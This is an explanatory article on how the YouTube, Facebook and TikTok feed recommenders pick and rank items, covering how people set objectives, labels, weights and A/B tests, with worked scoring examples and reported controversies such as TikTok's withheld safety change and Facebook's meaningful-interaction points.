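# Recommendation algorithms on YouTube, Facebook and TikTok: human-set objectives, learned behaviour and responsibility

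## What a feed recommender does and what people leave to it

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a collection too large to browse, and puts them in order. Shops use them to suggest products, and music services use them to suggest songs. On YouTube, Facebook and TikTok, the recommender fills the feed, the list of videos or posts that users see when they open the app. YouTube has two main feeds, the home page and the "Up Next" panel beside a playing video. Facebook's is called Feed, and TikTok's is called the For You feed.

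An engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommender for over a decade wrote for the company in 2021 that the early site ranked videos by popularity to make one "Trending" page for everybody, and that not many people watched those videos. By 2021, personalised recommendations accounted for more viewing than channel subscriptions or searches did.

### One request, from the stock to the screen

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes what happens in the second or so after an imaginary Facebook user, Juan, opens the app. The system first gathers the posts that his friends, his groups and the pages he follows have shared since his last login. It adds posts it ranked for him last time but he never reached, and older posts that have since started a conversation among his friends, for a total of more than a thousand candidates.

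Scoring all thousand posts carefully for each of two billion people would take too much computing power, so a lightweight model first cuts them to about 500. More powerful models then predict how likely Juan is to react to each remaining post in various ways. These predictions can favour different posts. For example, Juan may be more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. A formula combines the predictions into one score per post, and the system sorts the 500 posts by score. A last pass spreads out the types of post so that Juan does not get one video after another. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says that it then adds posts from accounts the user does not follow, and finally advertisements. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a description that the company updated in June 2026, a lightweight model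 still makes the first cut and about 500 posts still get a score.

Juan's candidates come mostly from people and pages he chose. YouTube does not use a social network to find videos, so its first stage has to search the whole stock, which holds billions of videos. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube now does part of this search. The stages are candidate generation (also known as retrieval), pre-ranking and ranking, and PLUM works at the retrieval stage. It gives each video an identifier, a short series of codes based on the video's content, so that similar videos tend to get similar identifiers. A language model then uses a user's recent history (roughly the last 100 videos, in one set of experiments) to generate the identifiers of videos the user is likely to click next, much as a chatbot generates the next word of a sentence. Fewer than 5% of the identifiers it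 generates match no real video. The others join the pool of candidates, along with those from YouTube's older retrieval models.

TikTok describes a similar sequence for its For You feed. The system retrieves a large number of videos that have passed moderation, predicts the chance that the user will like, share, finish or skip each one, adds the predictions into a score and sorts the videos by it. It then checks the top videos for similarity and, for instance, replaces one of two that use the same sound. Fixed rules apply at several points. One requires some videos from creators in the user's region, and another keeps videos from account holders under 16 out of the feed.

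All of this comes from the companies themselves, which deliberately leave out some details. Meta, for example, limits what it publishes about how it detects problematic posts so that bad actors cannot game the detection. But engineers at rival firms describe the same sequence of steps, so the outline is probably accurate.

### Why no person could choose the items

YouTube reports over 20 million new videos a day and over 200 billion daily views of Shorts, its short-video format. The research firm Omdia expected the total number of videos on YouTube to reach about 30 billion by early 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026).

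TikTok's enforcement figures imply that users upload about 400 million videos a day. IT-Online reports that the company removed 184,012,576 videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, which implies some 37 billion uploads that quarter. Because the 0.5% is rounded, the daily figure could be anywhere from roughly 370 to 450 million. An outside estimate, from Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) in *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, is lower but of the same order. They sampled post IDs to capture nearly every post in chosen slices of time, and estimated 269 million posts for the one day they studied.

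If each of Facebook's more than two billion users opens Feed once and the system scores 500 posts for each of them, it computes more than a trillion scores.

YouTube could not have people choose what each viewer watches, because there are too many views. Spending one second on picking each Short that a viewer watches would take nearly seven million people a day working eight-hour shifts, and each of them would also have to know something about the viewer. (Some views start from a search or a shared link, but too few to change the estimate much.) Limiting the choice to popular videos would not help much. By Omdia's count, the most-watched 1% of videos get 91% of viewing time, but that 1% is still some 300 million videos. People could more easily check the uploads, since a ten-second glance at each of the 20 million new videos a day would take about 7,000 people, which a company of YouTube's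 size could pay for.

No person could choose the items for every user's personalised feed, but an editor can make one selection for everybody, as editors at newspapers and television channels have always done. People decided to give each user a different feed, drawn from everything that anyone uploads, and that decision made it impossible for a person to do the choosing.

### Models, features, labels and loss

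In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that takes in facts and produces a prediction. It has a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers collect past examples, called training data, and a program, rather than a person, adjusts the parameters so that the predictions fit those examples better.

Each example consists of features, which are the facts the model gets as input, and a label, which is the outcome it should have predicted. One of Facebook's models predicts how likely a user is to scroll past a post. According to Meta, its features include the post's position in the feed, the average time the user spends on a post, and how often in the past seven days the user quickly scrolled past posts by the same friend. The natural label is whether the user scrolled past the post.

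The loss is a number that measures how far a prediction fell from the label, and training consists of changing the parameters so that the loss shrinks. For PLUM, the features are mainly the user's watch history and the video now playing, and the label is the video that the user clicked next. The loss for one click comes to

$$\text{loss} = -\,r \cdot \log p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the clicked video and $r$ is a reward, a number that says how much this click should matter. Take $r = 1$ and natural logarithms. If the model gave the clicked video a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; if it gave it one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6, and training pushes the parameters harder. In practice He and colleagues save computing time by using $r$ to decide which clicks enter the training data at all, and then count those clicks equally. The model trains on about 250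 million examples a day.

### What people set and what training finds

He and colleagues call $r$ a "handcrafted reward signal". People wrote $r$, but the model's roughly 4.2 billion parameters were learned in training, and nobody could predict which video the model would show a given user at a given moment. On all three platforms, people choose the objective, the data that the system may use, the labels and the constraints. Training then finds the policy, the rule that uses the system's data about a user and a moment to choose the items on the screen.

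People first state a recommender's objective in words. YouTube says its recommender should help viewers find videos they want to watch and maximise their long-term satisfaction. Facebook's team wrote in 2021 of creating the most long-term value for people. Staff cannot measure these goals directly, so they pick measurable stand-ins, which engineers call proxies, such as seconds watched or survey answers.

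Companies choose what data their recommenders may use, a choice that outsiders rarely notice. Meta's list of signals for ranking Feed includes the time of day and the phone's battery level and signal strength. A model may learn to use battery level in a way no engineer anticipated, but only because someone included it in the data. Users also have a small part in this choice, as they can pause or delete their watch history on YouTube.

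A change to Reels, Facebook's short-video format, shows how much the choice of label matters. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules for guessing interests marked a video as a match for a user, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time. Meta began asking randomly chosen users, in the middle of the feed, to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. It turned the answers into yes-or-no labels and trained a small extra model on them, and 63.2% of that model's matches were right. The model's output now feeds into the final scoring formula and also helps to retrieve candidates. Meta then ran an A/B test, a live experiment in which some users get the changed system and others the old one, on more than 10 million people. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by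 6.84%, and the feed carried more niche videos. Meta's staff changed the selection by changing what counted as a right answer, without picking the videos themselves. These are the company's own figures. Total engagement also rose by 5.2% in the same test, so the results don't show what Meta would do if satisfaction and engagement conflicted.

Constraints are limits that apply regardless of the predictions, like TikTok's rule on accounts under 16. Even some constraints rely on a trained model. YouTube has human evaluators rate videos against written guidelines, trains a model to imitate their ratings, and applies it to every video on the site. It then lowers the rank of any video that the model classes as "borderline", meaning close to breaking the rules. People set the standard and rated the videos used for training, but nobody has rated most of the videos that YouTube demotes this way.

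Training determines nearly everything a user would recognise as a recommendation. The YouTube engineer gives the example of a viewer who watches tennis and gets jazz, because other people who like the same tennis videos also like jazz. No employee wrote a rule that links the two. In this sense, the engineer could say that the system has no "recipe book", and YouTube can tell creators that the algorithm follows the audience. Both claims are fair about which video comes up, but they omit that YouTube decided which of the audience's actions count as enjoyment. Engineers craft that reward by hand, so at least part of the system does follow a recipe.

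### The sense in which a recommender acts autonomously

A recommender is autonomous in that it makes choices without a human approving each one, but it does not choose its own objective. People arguing about feeds often conflate these two kinds of autonomy.

People leave individual recommendations largely to the models. Because the models keep training on new user behaviour, their policy changes from day to day, and staff see averages rather than reviewing the changes item by item. When He and colleagues compared PLUM with YouTube's best existing retrieval model, 95% of PLUM's Shorts recommendations were spread over 13 times as many different videos as 95% of those from the existing model. In a live experiment, adding PLUM's candidates raised views of long videos by 0.80% and measured satisfaction with them by 0.06%. A team can use such figures to judge a new model after seeing, at most,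 a small fraction of its recommendations. Much of the moderation also happens without people reviewing each video. Of the 184 million videos that TikTok removed in early 2026, automated tools detected and took down 178 million.

The objective, on the other hand, changes only when people change it. Even if clicks are a poor guide, more training will not make PLUM predict something else. Someone has to rewrite $r$ or change the label.

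### Three things that go by the name "the algorithm"

The term "the algorithm" is misleading mainly because public debate uses it for three things that different people can control: the code that engineers write, the trained model (the parameters produced by running that code on data), and the company's tuning process, in which staff set objectives, run tests and decide which version goes live. The singular is also a little misleading, since Meta says that its AI systems consist of many models and dynamic rules.

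The sale of TikTok's American business shows why it matters to distinguish them. In January 2026 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, moved the American service into TikTok USDS, a joint venture owned mainly by American investors. ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the venture, which will "retrain, test, and update" it, according to the announcement on the investment firm Silver Lake's website. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture would retrain the recommender on American data and review the app's code. In May, Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote to the venture's president to ask what these safeguards amount to.

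Markey cites an estimate that TikTok's algorithms, including moderation, run to two billion lines of code. Markey also cites a forecast by Oracle, the cloud company that hosts TikTok's American data, that a review would take three years. The code shows how the system trains and combines predictions, but even a finished review would not be enough to predict what a given user will see, because that also depends on parameters that are not in the code.

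Retraining changes the model even if the code stays the same, because training only on the behaviour of American users gives different parameters and so a different feed. Markey wanted to know whether the retraining would cover the core recommender or only portions of it, and whether it would use records of behaviour or just profile data.

Neither safeguard determines who runs the tuning process. The venture could retrain every model on American data and still pursue an objective that ByteDance had set. Markey asked which operational, developmental and governance functions stay with ByteDance, and who designs, trains and fine-tunes each model. He complained that, four months after the deal, the venture had disclosed too little for outsiders to tell.

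## From a company goal to a scoring formula

To turn a stated goal, such as TikTok's mission to "inspire creativity and bring joy", into a score for each video, staff first choose a headline metric, the figure by which the company judges its progress. They then look for events in the app that seem to drive that metric, train a model to predict each event, and give each prediction a weight. The weighted predictions add up to the video's score.

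These steps are easiest to follow at TikTok, because an employee leaked an internal document about them. Engineers in Beijing had written the document, "TikTok Algo 101", for colleagues without a technical background. Ben Smith described it in December 2021 in his New York Times column *How TikTok reads your mind*, and a TikTok spokesperson confirmed that it was authentic. According to Gizmodo, the employee who leaked it was disturbed by how the app pushed users towards sad videos.

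### From daily users to likes and comments

In the document, TikTok's "ultimate goal" is to add daily active users, the people who open the app on a given day. One recommendation has no measurable effect on that total, so the engineers worked backwards from it to two closely related metrics for the recommender to optimise, retention (whether a user comes back) and time spent. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article in the machine-learning newsletter The Batch, describes a flowchart in which both metrics depend largely on interactions such as likes and comments, and on the quality of the videos. The flowchart links quality to how often creators upload and whether they can earn money.

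Each arrow in a chart like this is a guess about cause and effect. A like is a fair sign that someone enjoyed a video. A comment is a weaker sign, since people also comment on videos that make them angry. Time spent is an imperfect sign too, since someone can spend an hour in the app and regret it. As with PLUM and clicks, more training won't correct a bad choice of event.

TikTok publicly describes its feed in terms of joy and discovery rather than daily users, and American states are suing over the difference. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts, in its *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), alleges that TikTok designs the app to maximise time spent but denies it. The State of Hawai‘i, in its *Complaint; Summons* (2025), quotes a statement in a TikTok document that the advertising business "encourages optimization for time spent in the app". Courts may not accept the states' account of the company's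 motives, and people also return to apps because they enjoy them. But the leaked document supports the states on the narrower question of which metrics the recommender optimised for in 2021.

### One prediction and one weight per event

The general form of a scoring formula is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{e} p_e \times w_e$$

The sum runs over events $e$, such as a like or a comment. The term $p_e$ is a model's prediction of the event for this user and this video. It is a probability if the event either happens or doesn't, and an amount for something like seconds watched. The weight $w_e$ sets how much the event counts. It can be negative, for example for a tap on "not interested". If it is zero, the event has no effect on the score, however well the model predicts it.

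TikTok's simplified version has four terms:

$$P_{\text{like}}V_{\text{like}} + P_{\text{comment}}V_{\text{comment}} + E_{\text{playtime}}V_{\text{playtime}} + P_{\text{play}}V_{\text{play}}$$

The Times did not define the symbols, and other publications interpreted them differently. Gizmodo treated the terms as facts about the video, such as how many likes it has. The Batch read $P$ and $E$ as predictions about one user, and $V$ as the value that TikTok puts on each action. Gizmodo's reading would make most of the formula the same for every user, which is hard to reconcile with a personalised feed. The Batch's reading is almost certainly right, because TikTok's Chinese sister app later published a formula of that kind. If $V$ is what an action is worth to TikTok, the score estimates what TikTok gains by showing a particular video to a particular user.

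TikTok seems to use the word "weight" both for numbers that people set and for numbers that training finds. In a statement that Tubefilter (2020) quotes, the company said that finishing a longer video gets greater weight than the viewer and the creator being in the same country. Being in the same country isn't something a user does in response to a video, so it cannot have a $V$ of its own. It is a feature that affects the score only through the predictions, and training determines how much it affects them.

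### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A user opens the app, and the recommender has two videos to compare. The model gives both the same chance that the user will play them at all, so the play term is equal and drops out. The weights are 1 for a like, 5 for a comment and 0.02 for each second watched. Video A's score is then

$$0.10 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 5 + 20 \times 0.02 = 0.55$$

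and video B's is

$$0.04 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 5 + 15 \times 0.02 = 0.59$$

so B comes first. Now someone at the company cuts the comment weight from 5 to 2.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Predicted chance of a comment | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Predicted viewing time | 20 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Score with comment weight 5 | 0.55 | **0.59** |
| Score with comment weight 2 | **0.52** | 0.44 |

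With the lower weight, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.44, so A now ranks higher. The models' predictions and the user are the same as before. The order changed because a person changed one number. That person decided that videos like A should rank above videos like B whenever the predictions look like this, but did not pick video A itself and may never have heard of it.

Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling all of them doubles every score. With the first set, a comment counts as much as five likes or 250 seconds of viewing. Staff who set the comment weight at 5 may never have asked whether a comment is worth about four minutes of someone's time, but the formula scores the two about equally. In this example, B ranks first only if the comment weight is above 4.

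A large weight also magnifies the model's mistakes. If B's true chance of a comment is 0.04 rather than the predicted 0.05, its score under the first set of weights should be 0.54, which is below A's, so an error of one percentage point is enough to reverse the order.

### What the leaked formula leaves out

The engineers called the equation "highly simplified" and wrote that the real one is much more complicated but follows the same logic. The Times gave no values for the weights. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist, reviewed the document for the newspaper. FlowingData quotes him as saying that it lacked detail about how TikTok makes its predictions. He called the description of the system "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff" and attributed TikTok's advantage to its enormous amount of data and its engaged users.

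The formula also doesn't cover everything TikTok says it wants. Smith lists four goals for the algorithm: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". All four terms of the equation are things a user does with a single video. No term represents a creator's income or whether the user will still have the app next year. Adjustments outside the equation may account for some of this. The Batch mentions one that could raise the rank of videos by creators whose work the user has watched before.

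ByteDance owns both TikTok and Douyin, the Chinese version of the app. Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* cites a finding by the news site Protocol that a Chinese guide, apparently to Douyin's recommender, had been circulating online since January 2021 with the same formula, word for word. The TikTok document also referred employees to a page on launching changes to the recommender that served both apps.

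Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure* reports that Douyin launched a website in 2025 to explain its recommender. The site's formula again multiplies predicted probability by a value weight. Cognitive Technology Team's *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, a summary of one of the site's pages, lists many more than four predicted actions, including follows, shares, saves, dislikes, taps on the creator's picture and time spent in the comments. Feedback can have positive or negative value. The score also includes creators' earnings and the health of the "ecosystem", which look like versions of the creator value and platform value that Smith listed.

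Early in 2026 Douyin added an interactive demonstration, which 心月 describes on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Visitors can see the score the algorithm computes for an imaginary user and a video, shift the recommendations by time of day, and increase a random disturbance that makes the list more varied. If the live system also adds randomness, even someone who knew every prediction and weight could not say exactly what a user will see.

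It is unclear how much of this applies to TikTok today. Douyin and TikTok shared a formula in 2021, but Douyin's disclosures cover a different app under a different regulator, and the American TikTok now has separate owners. TikTok probably still uses the same form of calculation, though the list of events and the weights may well differ.

### How people choose the weights

Past behaviour is a poor guide to setting weights. People who comment a lot may also return to the app more often, but perhaps only because they liked it more to begin with. In that case, showing everyone videos that provoke comments would not make them return more often. To find out what a weight does, a company has to change it for some users and compare them with the rest.

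An A/B test, like the one Meta ran on Reels, gives one randomly chosen group a comment weight of, say, 5 and the other a weight of 2. Because the assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in age, taste and everything else, measured or not. If their behaviour then differs by more than chance can explain, the weight is the cause. Quadrupling the number of users halves the typical difference that chance produces, so platforms with a billion users can detect very small effects, like PLUM's on satisfaction.

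The metric a company cares about most tends to move least. Wizwand's *Short-video Recommendation on Douyin online A/B one-month (test)*, a table that software compiled from published results, lists figures for a new Douyin model from November 2025, apparently in per cent. The rate at which users finished videos rose by 3.3, likes by 1.8, comments by 1.6 and time in the app by 0.93. Users' activity over 30 days, the closest of these to a count of daily users, rose by 0.12. The test changed the model rather than the weights, and the software may have introduced errors into the table. But the pattern helps to explain why teams rely on proxies, which moved more within the month.

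A test like this often shows that a change improves some metrics and worsens others. Companies handle some of these conflicts with limits, often called guardrails. A change may go live if it improves the target metric and certain other metrics don't fall by more than a set amount. Hawai‘i alleges that TikTok has strict limits on any change, including safety changes, that could reduce the time users spend in the app.

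Kentucky's lawsuit alleges that a TikTok executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved a tool that prompts teenagers about how long they have spent in the app only on the condition that its effect on "core metrics" was minimal (KSL, *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*). In a test, the tool cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) quotes a project manager as writing, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." If the allegation is true, TikTok used a guardrail to keep a safety feature from substantially reducing time spent. A company could also use a guardrail to reject any change that raises time spent if more users say in surveys that they regret the time.

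The states' cases concern safety tools, and no public document shows TikTok's staff settling on a particular weight. Douyin's site comes closest. Viewers finish mid-length videos less often than short ones, so a formula based only on the chance of an interaction would push good longer videos down the feed. To counter this, Douyin adjusts the values it puts on different actions, and it says it keeps adjusting them. Software can try thousands of settings, and a test can show how each one affects longer videos, but somebody has to decide that those videos deserve the help. The same is true of any trade between metrics. If one setting brings 1% more comments and 0.1% fewer returning users, a test can measure both changes, but an executive has to decide whether to accept them.

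### Why a short test can pick the wrong weight

A change that people enjoy this week may drive them away by next year. For example, according to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, TikTok's engineers knew that a user who gets only one type of video will grow bored and leave, and they proposed a daily limit on videos with the same tags. For any single slot in the feed, though, another video of the user's favourite type may still have the highest score.

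Suppose, again with invented numbers, that new weights raise viewing from 60 to 62 minutes a day for each user who stays, but make the feed more repetitive, so that 3% of users quit the app each month instead of 2%. The company tests the new weights for a week on 100,000 people and compares them with another 100,000 who keep the old weights. At the end of the week, the test group is watching about 3% more but has lost slightly more users. If 60% of people open the app on a given day, the extra loss is about 140 daily users out of 60,000, and chance alone often produces a gap of 200. On these results, the company would adopt the new weights.

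But the losses add up. After a little over three months, the two groups watch the same total amount. After a year, the group with the new weights has about 12% fewer users left and watches about 9% less. A test on ten million people would have detected the loss of daily users within the week, but someone would still have had to take a 0.25% drop seriously when viewing was up 3%.

A test can also mislead because it doesn't show how creators will respond. They have little reason to change their videos while a new weight applies to only 1% of users, but they do once it applies to everyone. If likes start to count for more, creators ask for likes, and a like becomes a worse sign of enjoyment than it was during the test. The Batch reports that TikTok's recommender penalises videos that explicitly ask viewers to like them, so its engineers had evidently met this problem.

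Companies can catch slower effects by launching a change for most users and keeping a small group on the old version for months. TikTok calls this a backtest. In 2021 it changed its recommender to break up runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports, citing a sealed company document, that TikTok withheld the change from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022, within a month of entering the group. According to the document, the company had weighed safety against "the ability to measure impact on DAU (daily active users) and core metrics".

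The test ran for up to a year, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*. In the same document, from March 2023, TikTok's reviewers recommended shrinking the group to under 1% of users and the test to seven days. The company would have lost little by shrinking the group, because with 1.5 million people instead of 15 million, chance differences are about three times as large but still tiny. A one-week test would have left each person without the safeguard for far less time, but a week is too short to show whether people with the safer feed keep using TikTok for longer. Evidence that they do could have given a company that counts daily users a commercial reason to keep the safeguard. A former leader in TikTok's trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the group was too large and that the test should have excluded minors and content such as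 suicide videos.

TikTok says that the test was routine and that it has since refined its methods. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* raises the question of whether the company would have withdrawn the safer feed if it had hurt the metrics. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok asking for the test results and every metric it had used to judge them (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026). They also asked whether the company had ever dropped or significantly changed a safety feature after finding that the feature could affect engagement, and requested an answer by 1 September 2026.

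## How YouTube and Facebook changed what they optimise

YouTube and Facebook have left a fuller record of what they changed and why than TikTok, which has not published its weights or the reasons for them. YouTube's engineers have written about their objectives in company posts and research papers. Facebook's record comes largely from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to American authorities in 2021. At both companies, staff chose an objective for the recommender, disliked some of the results and changed the objective.

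### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who described the recommender for YouTube in 2021, illustrates the company's early trouble with clicks using the example of a viewer looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. A video's title and thumbnail suggest that it shows the match, but it turns out to be a fan talking about the match in a bedroom. The viewer tries another recommendation, finds another fan, and keeps clicking until they find the footage.

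A viewer who needs five attempts to find a video they want to watch clicks five times, whereas a good first recommendation would have got one click, so bad recommendations did better when measured in clicks. Creators also had an incentive to use clickbait (titles and thumbnails that promise more than the video delivers), because a disappointed viewer's click counted as much as a delighted viewer's.

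YouTube reached this conclusion in 2011 and added watch time to the recommender in 2012. Someone who watches 20 minutes of highlights and a few seconds of commentary has clicked on both, but the watch times show which one they wanted. Views fell by 20% immediately after the change. Some of the lost views were presumably wasted clicks like the four in the Wimbledon example, so losing them would have hurt the people who made those videos but not the viewers.

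Goodrow writes that YouTube accepted the drop because it cared more about giving viewers value. This is the company's own account, written nine years later. Longer viewing also leaves room for more advertisements, so the change may not have been much of a sacrifice. By 2017 people were watching a billion hours of YouTube a day, according to a company figure cited in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023).

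Watch time also has a flaw, which Goodrow illustrates with his own habits. He has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language on YouTube or improving his cooking. An hour of random videos adds as much to watch time as an hour of language lessons, so training a model only on watch time gives the lessons no advantage.

### YouTube asks viewers what they thought

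YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars and explain the rating. It uses the answers to measure "valued watchtime", the time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars. If someone watches for an hour but would rate only 20 minutes of it four or five stars, their watch time is 60 minutes and their valued watchtime is 20.

A creator asked Goodrow in 2021 whether it was better for a viewer to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. He replied that it depended on which video the viewer would find more satisfying, and that satisfaction was the most important thing for the recommender "after responsibility" (Tubefilter, 2021). By responsibility he meant the limits that YouTube sets regardless of what viewers think of a video. Some people may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube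 doesn't want to recommend it.

### How a few answers become a score for everyone

Viewers don't answer surveys about most of the videos they watch, so YouTube trained a model on the star ratings it did collect to predict the missing ones. The model's inputs have to be things YouTube knows about every viewer, such as what they watched and for how long. If people who finish and share a certain kind of video usually give it five stars, the model will predict a high rating for someone who is likely to do the same, even if that person has never answered a survey.

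Predicted satisfaction therefore still depends on behaviour, but the surveys can change how much a particular behaviour counts. Goodrow gives the example of a viewer who shares everything, including videos they rate one or two stars. A share from that viewer is weak evidence of satisfaction, so the system learns to give it little weight.

The people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 heavy viewers and 1,000 light viewers whether they liked a video. Of the heavy viewers, 100 answer and 80 of them liked it. Of the light viewers, only 20 answer and 8 of them liked it. In total, 88 of the 120 answers are positive, or 73%. But if the people who answered are typical of their groups, 80% of heavy viewers and 40% of light viewers liked the video, so 60% of the 2,000 viewers liked it.

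The usual correction is to give more weight to answers from people who rarely answer. One in ten heavy viewers answered, so each of their answers counts 10 times, and one in fifty light viewers answered, so each of theirs counts 50 times:

$$\frac{80 \times 10 + 8 \times 50}{100 \times 10 + 20 \times 50} = \frac{1200}{2000} = 60\%$$

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta corrected survey results for users who did not answer. They estimated each user's chance of answering from facts such as age, region, activity and time on the platform. They then weighted the answers so that the respondents resembled everyone who had been asked, and trimmed the most extreme estimates so that a few unlikely respondents would not dominate the result.

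This corrects only for differences the company can see. Suppose that light viewers who liked the video were twice as likely to answer as those who didn't like it. Then 8 positive answers out of 20 would mean that only 25% of light viewers liked it, rather than 40%, and weighting by age or activity would not reveal the error. A model trained on the answers would overestimate how much light viewers enjoy such videos. YouTube tests its model against answers held back from training, but those also come from people who chose to answer, so the test would miss the error too. Google researchers studied this problem in a 2020 paper by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*.

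### Hand-tuned weights in YouTube's ranking

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google, is the most detailed public account of how YouTube combines its goals. It describes the ranking stage for the panel beside a playing video. A single neural network takes a few hundred candidate videos and makes several predictions about each. The paper divides these into engagement objectives, such as whether the viewer will click and how long they will watch, and satisfaction objectives, such as whether they will like the video, dismiss it or rate it highly.

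The system then combines the predictions into one score through "weighted multiplication". The paper doesn't print the formula, but the term normally means raising each prediction to the power of its weight and multiplying the results:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{k} \hat{y}_k^{\,w_k}$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the prediction for objective $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. TikTok's leaked formula adds its terms instead. In a sum, a long predicted viewing time can make up for a satisfaction prediction close to zero. In a product this is much harder, because a number close to zero pulls down the whole score.

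Suppose a model predicts that a viewer will watch a celebrity quarrel for 8 minutes, with a 20% chance of a high rating, and a documentary for 5 minutes, with a 40% chance. Each video's score is its predicted viewing time multiplied by its chance of a high rating, with each raised to the power of its weight. Let the weight on viewing time be 1. If the weight on satisfaction is 0, the quarrel scores 8 and the documentary 5. If the weight on satisfaction is 1, the quarrel scores 1.6 and the documentary 2.0. The order flips at a satisfaction weight of about 0.68, where the quarrel's 60% longer viewing time makes up for its lower chance of a high rating.

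Staff set these weights by hand. According to Zhao and colleagues, they look for the values that do best on engagement and satisfaction together. That goal is clear when a change improves both, as in one live test where a redesigned network raised the time people spent watching recommended videos by 0.45% and their survey ratings by 3.07%. But when staff can change only the weights, they may have to give up some of one for the other, and the paper doesn't report how much of one YouTube gives up to gain a given amount of the other.

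YouTube's critics and staff disagree about its priorities. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, argues that the platform still puts engagement ahead of well-being despite its talk of satisfaction, citing a 2019 paper by Zhao and other Google engineers. The paper cannot settle the question because it does not give the weights assigned to engagement and satisfaction. Satisfaction is also a broader category in the paper than in YouTube's public statements, since it includes likes and dismissals as well as survey ratings. A like is a sign of enjoyment, but Facebook counts it as engagement.

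YouTube tells creators in its current guidance that long-term satisfaction is one of the recommender's two goals. It lists survey responses among the signals it uses, along with how long people watch and which videos they ignore. Todd Beaupré of YouTube said the company wants to know how viewers feel as well as what they do, according to Search Engine Journal, which adds that clicks and watch time remain important. YouTube has kept each older signal as it added a new one, and has changed how much the signals count.

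### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In 2017 Facebook was worried that people were interacting less, as comments, likes and reshares fell through the year. In their Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz found from the company's internal documents that people's posts about their own lives had been declining for longer, and that nothing the company tried had stopped the decline. Staff never fully worked out why, though they suspected that professional video was crowding out posts from friends.

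In a May 2018 presentation quoted in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, another employee suggested that ranking itself might discourage personal posts. The employee reasoned that a ranked feed rarely shows people posts from friends with whom they have little in common, so they can add distant acquaintances with almost no effect on what they see. Friend lists then fill up with these acquaintances, and people share less of their lives with them. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.

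In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed, announced a change of objective in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. He warned publishers that they might lose readers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. Staff also had a business reason, which the company publicised less, because they feared that people who stopped interacting would eventually leave. One employee gave both reasons in a training video, saying that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

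Facebook called the new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff had just over a month to decide what each kind of interaction should count for, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an article for CNN based on the same leak. An internal note from December 2017 gave these values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
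| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz give different values for replies to invitations, but agree on the rest.) Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

The staff drew on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also ran experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write. So a comment's 30 points probably reflect in part how well comments get people to post again, which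 is useful to Facebook even if the comment meant little to anyone.

A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so an insult such as "You are a complete idiot" would qualify. That comment would earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points from a stranger, as much as nine likes from friends if those count in full. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the company's research seemed quite limited, since there was no mention in the note of asking people about the content of the posts and comments.

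MSI counts interactions after they happen, so staff could use it to judge a change to the feed. The ranking system has to predict interactions before anyone has seen the post, and it gave them similar weights. A badly chosen weight could therefore promote the wrong posts and also make the result look like progress.

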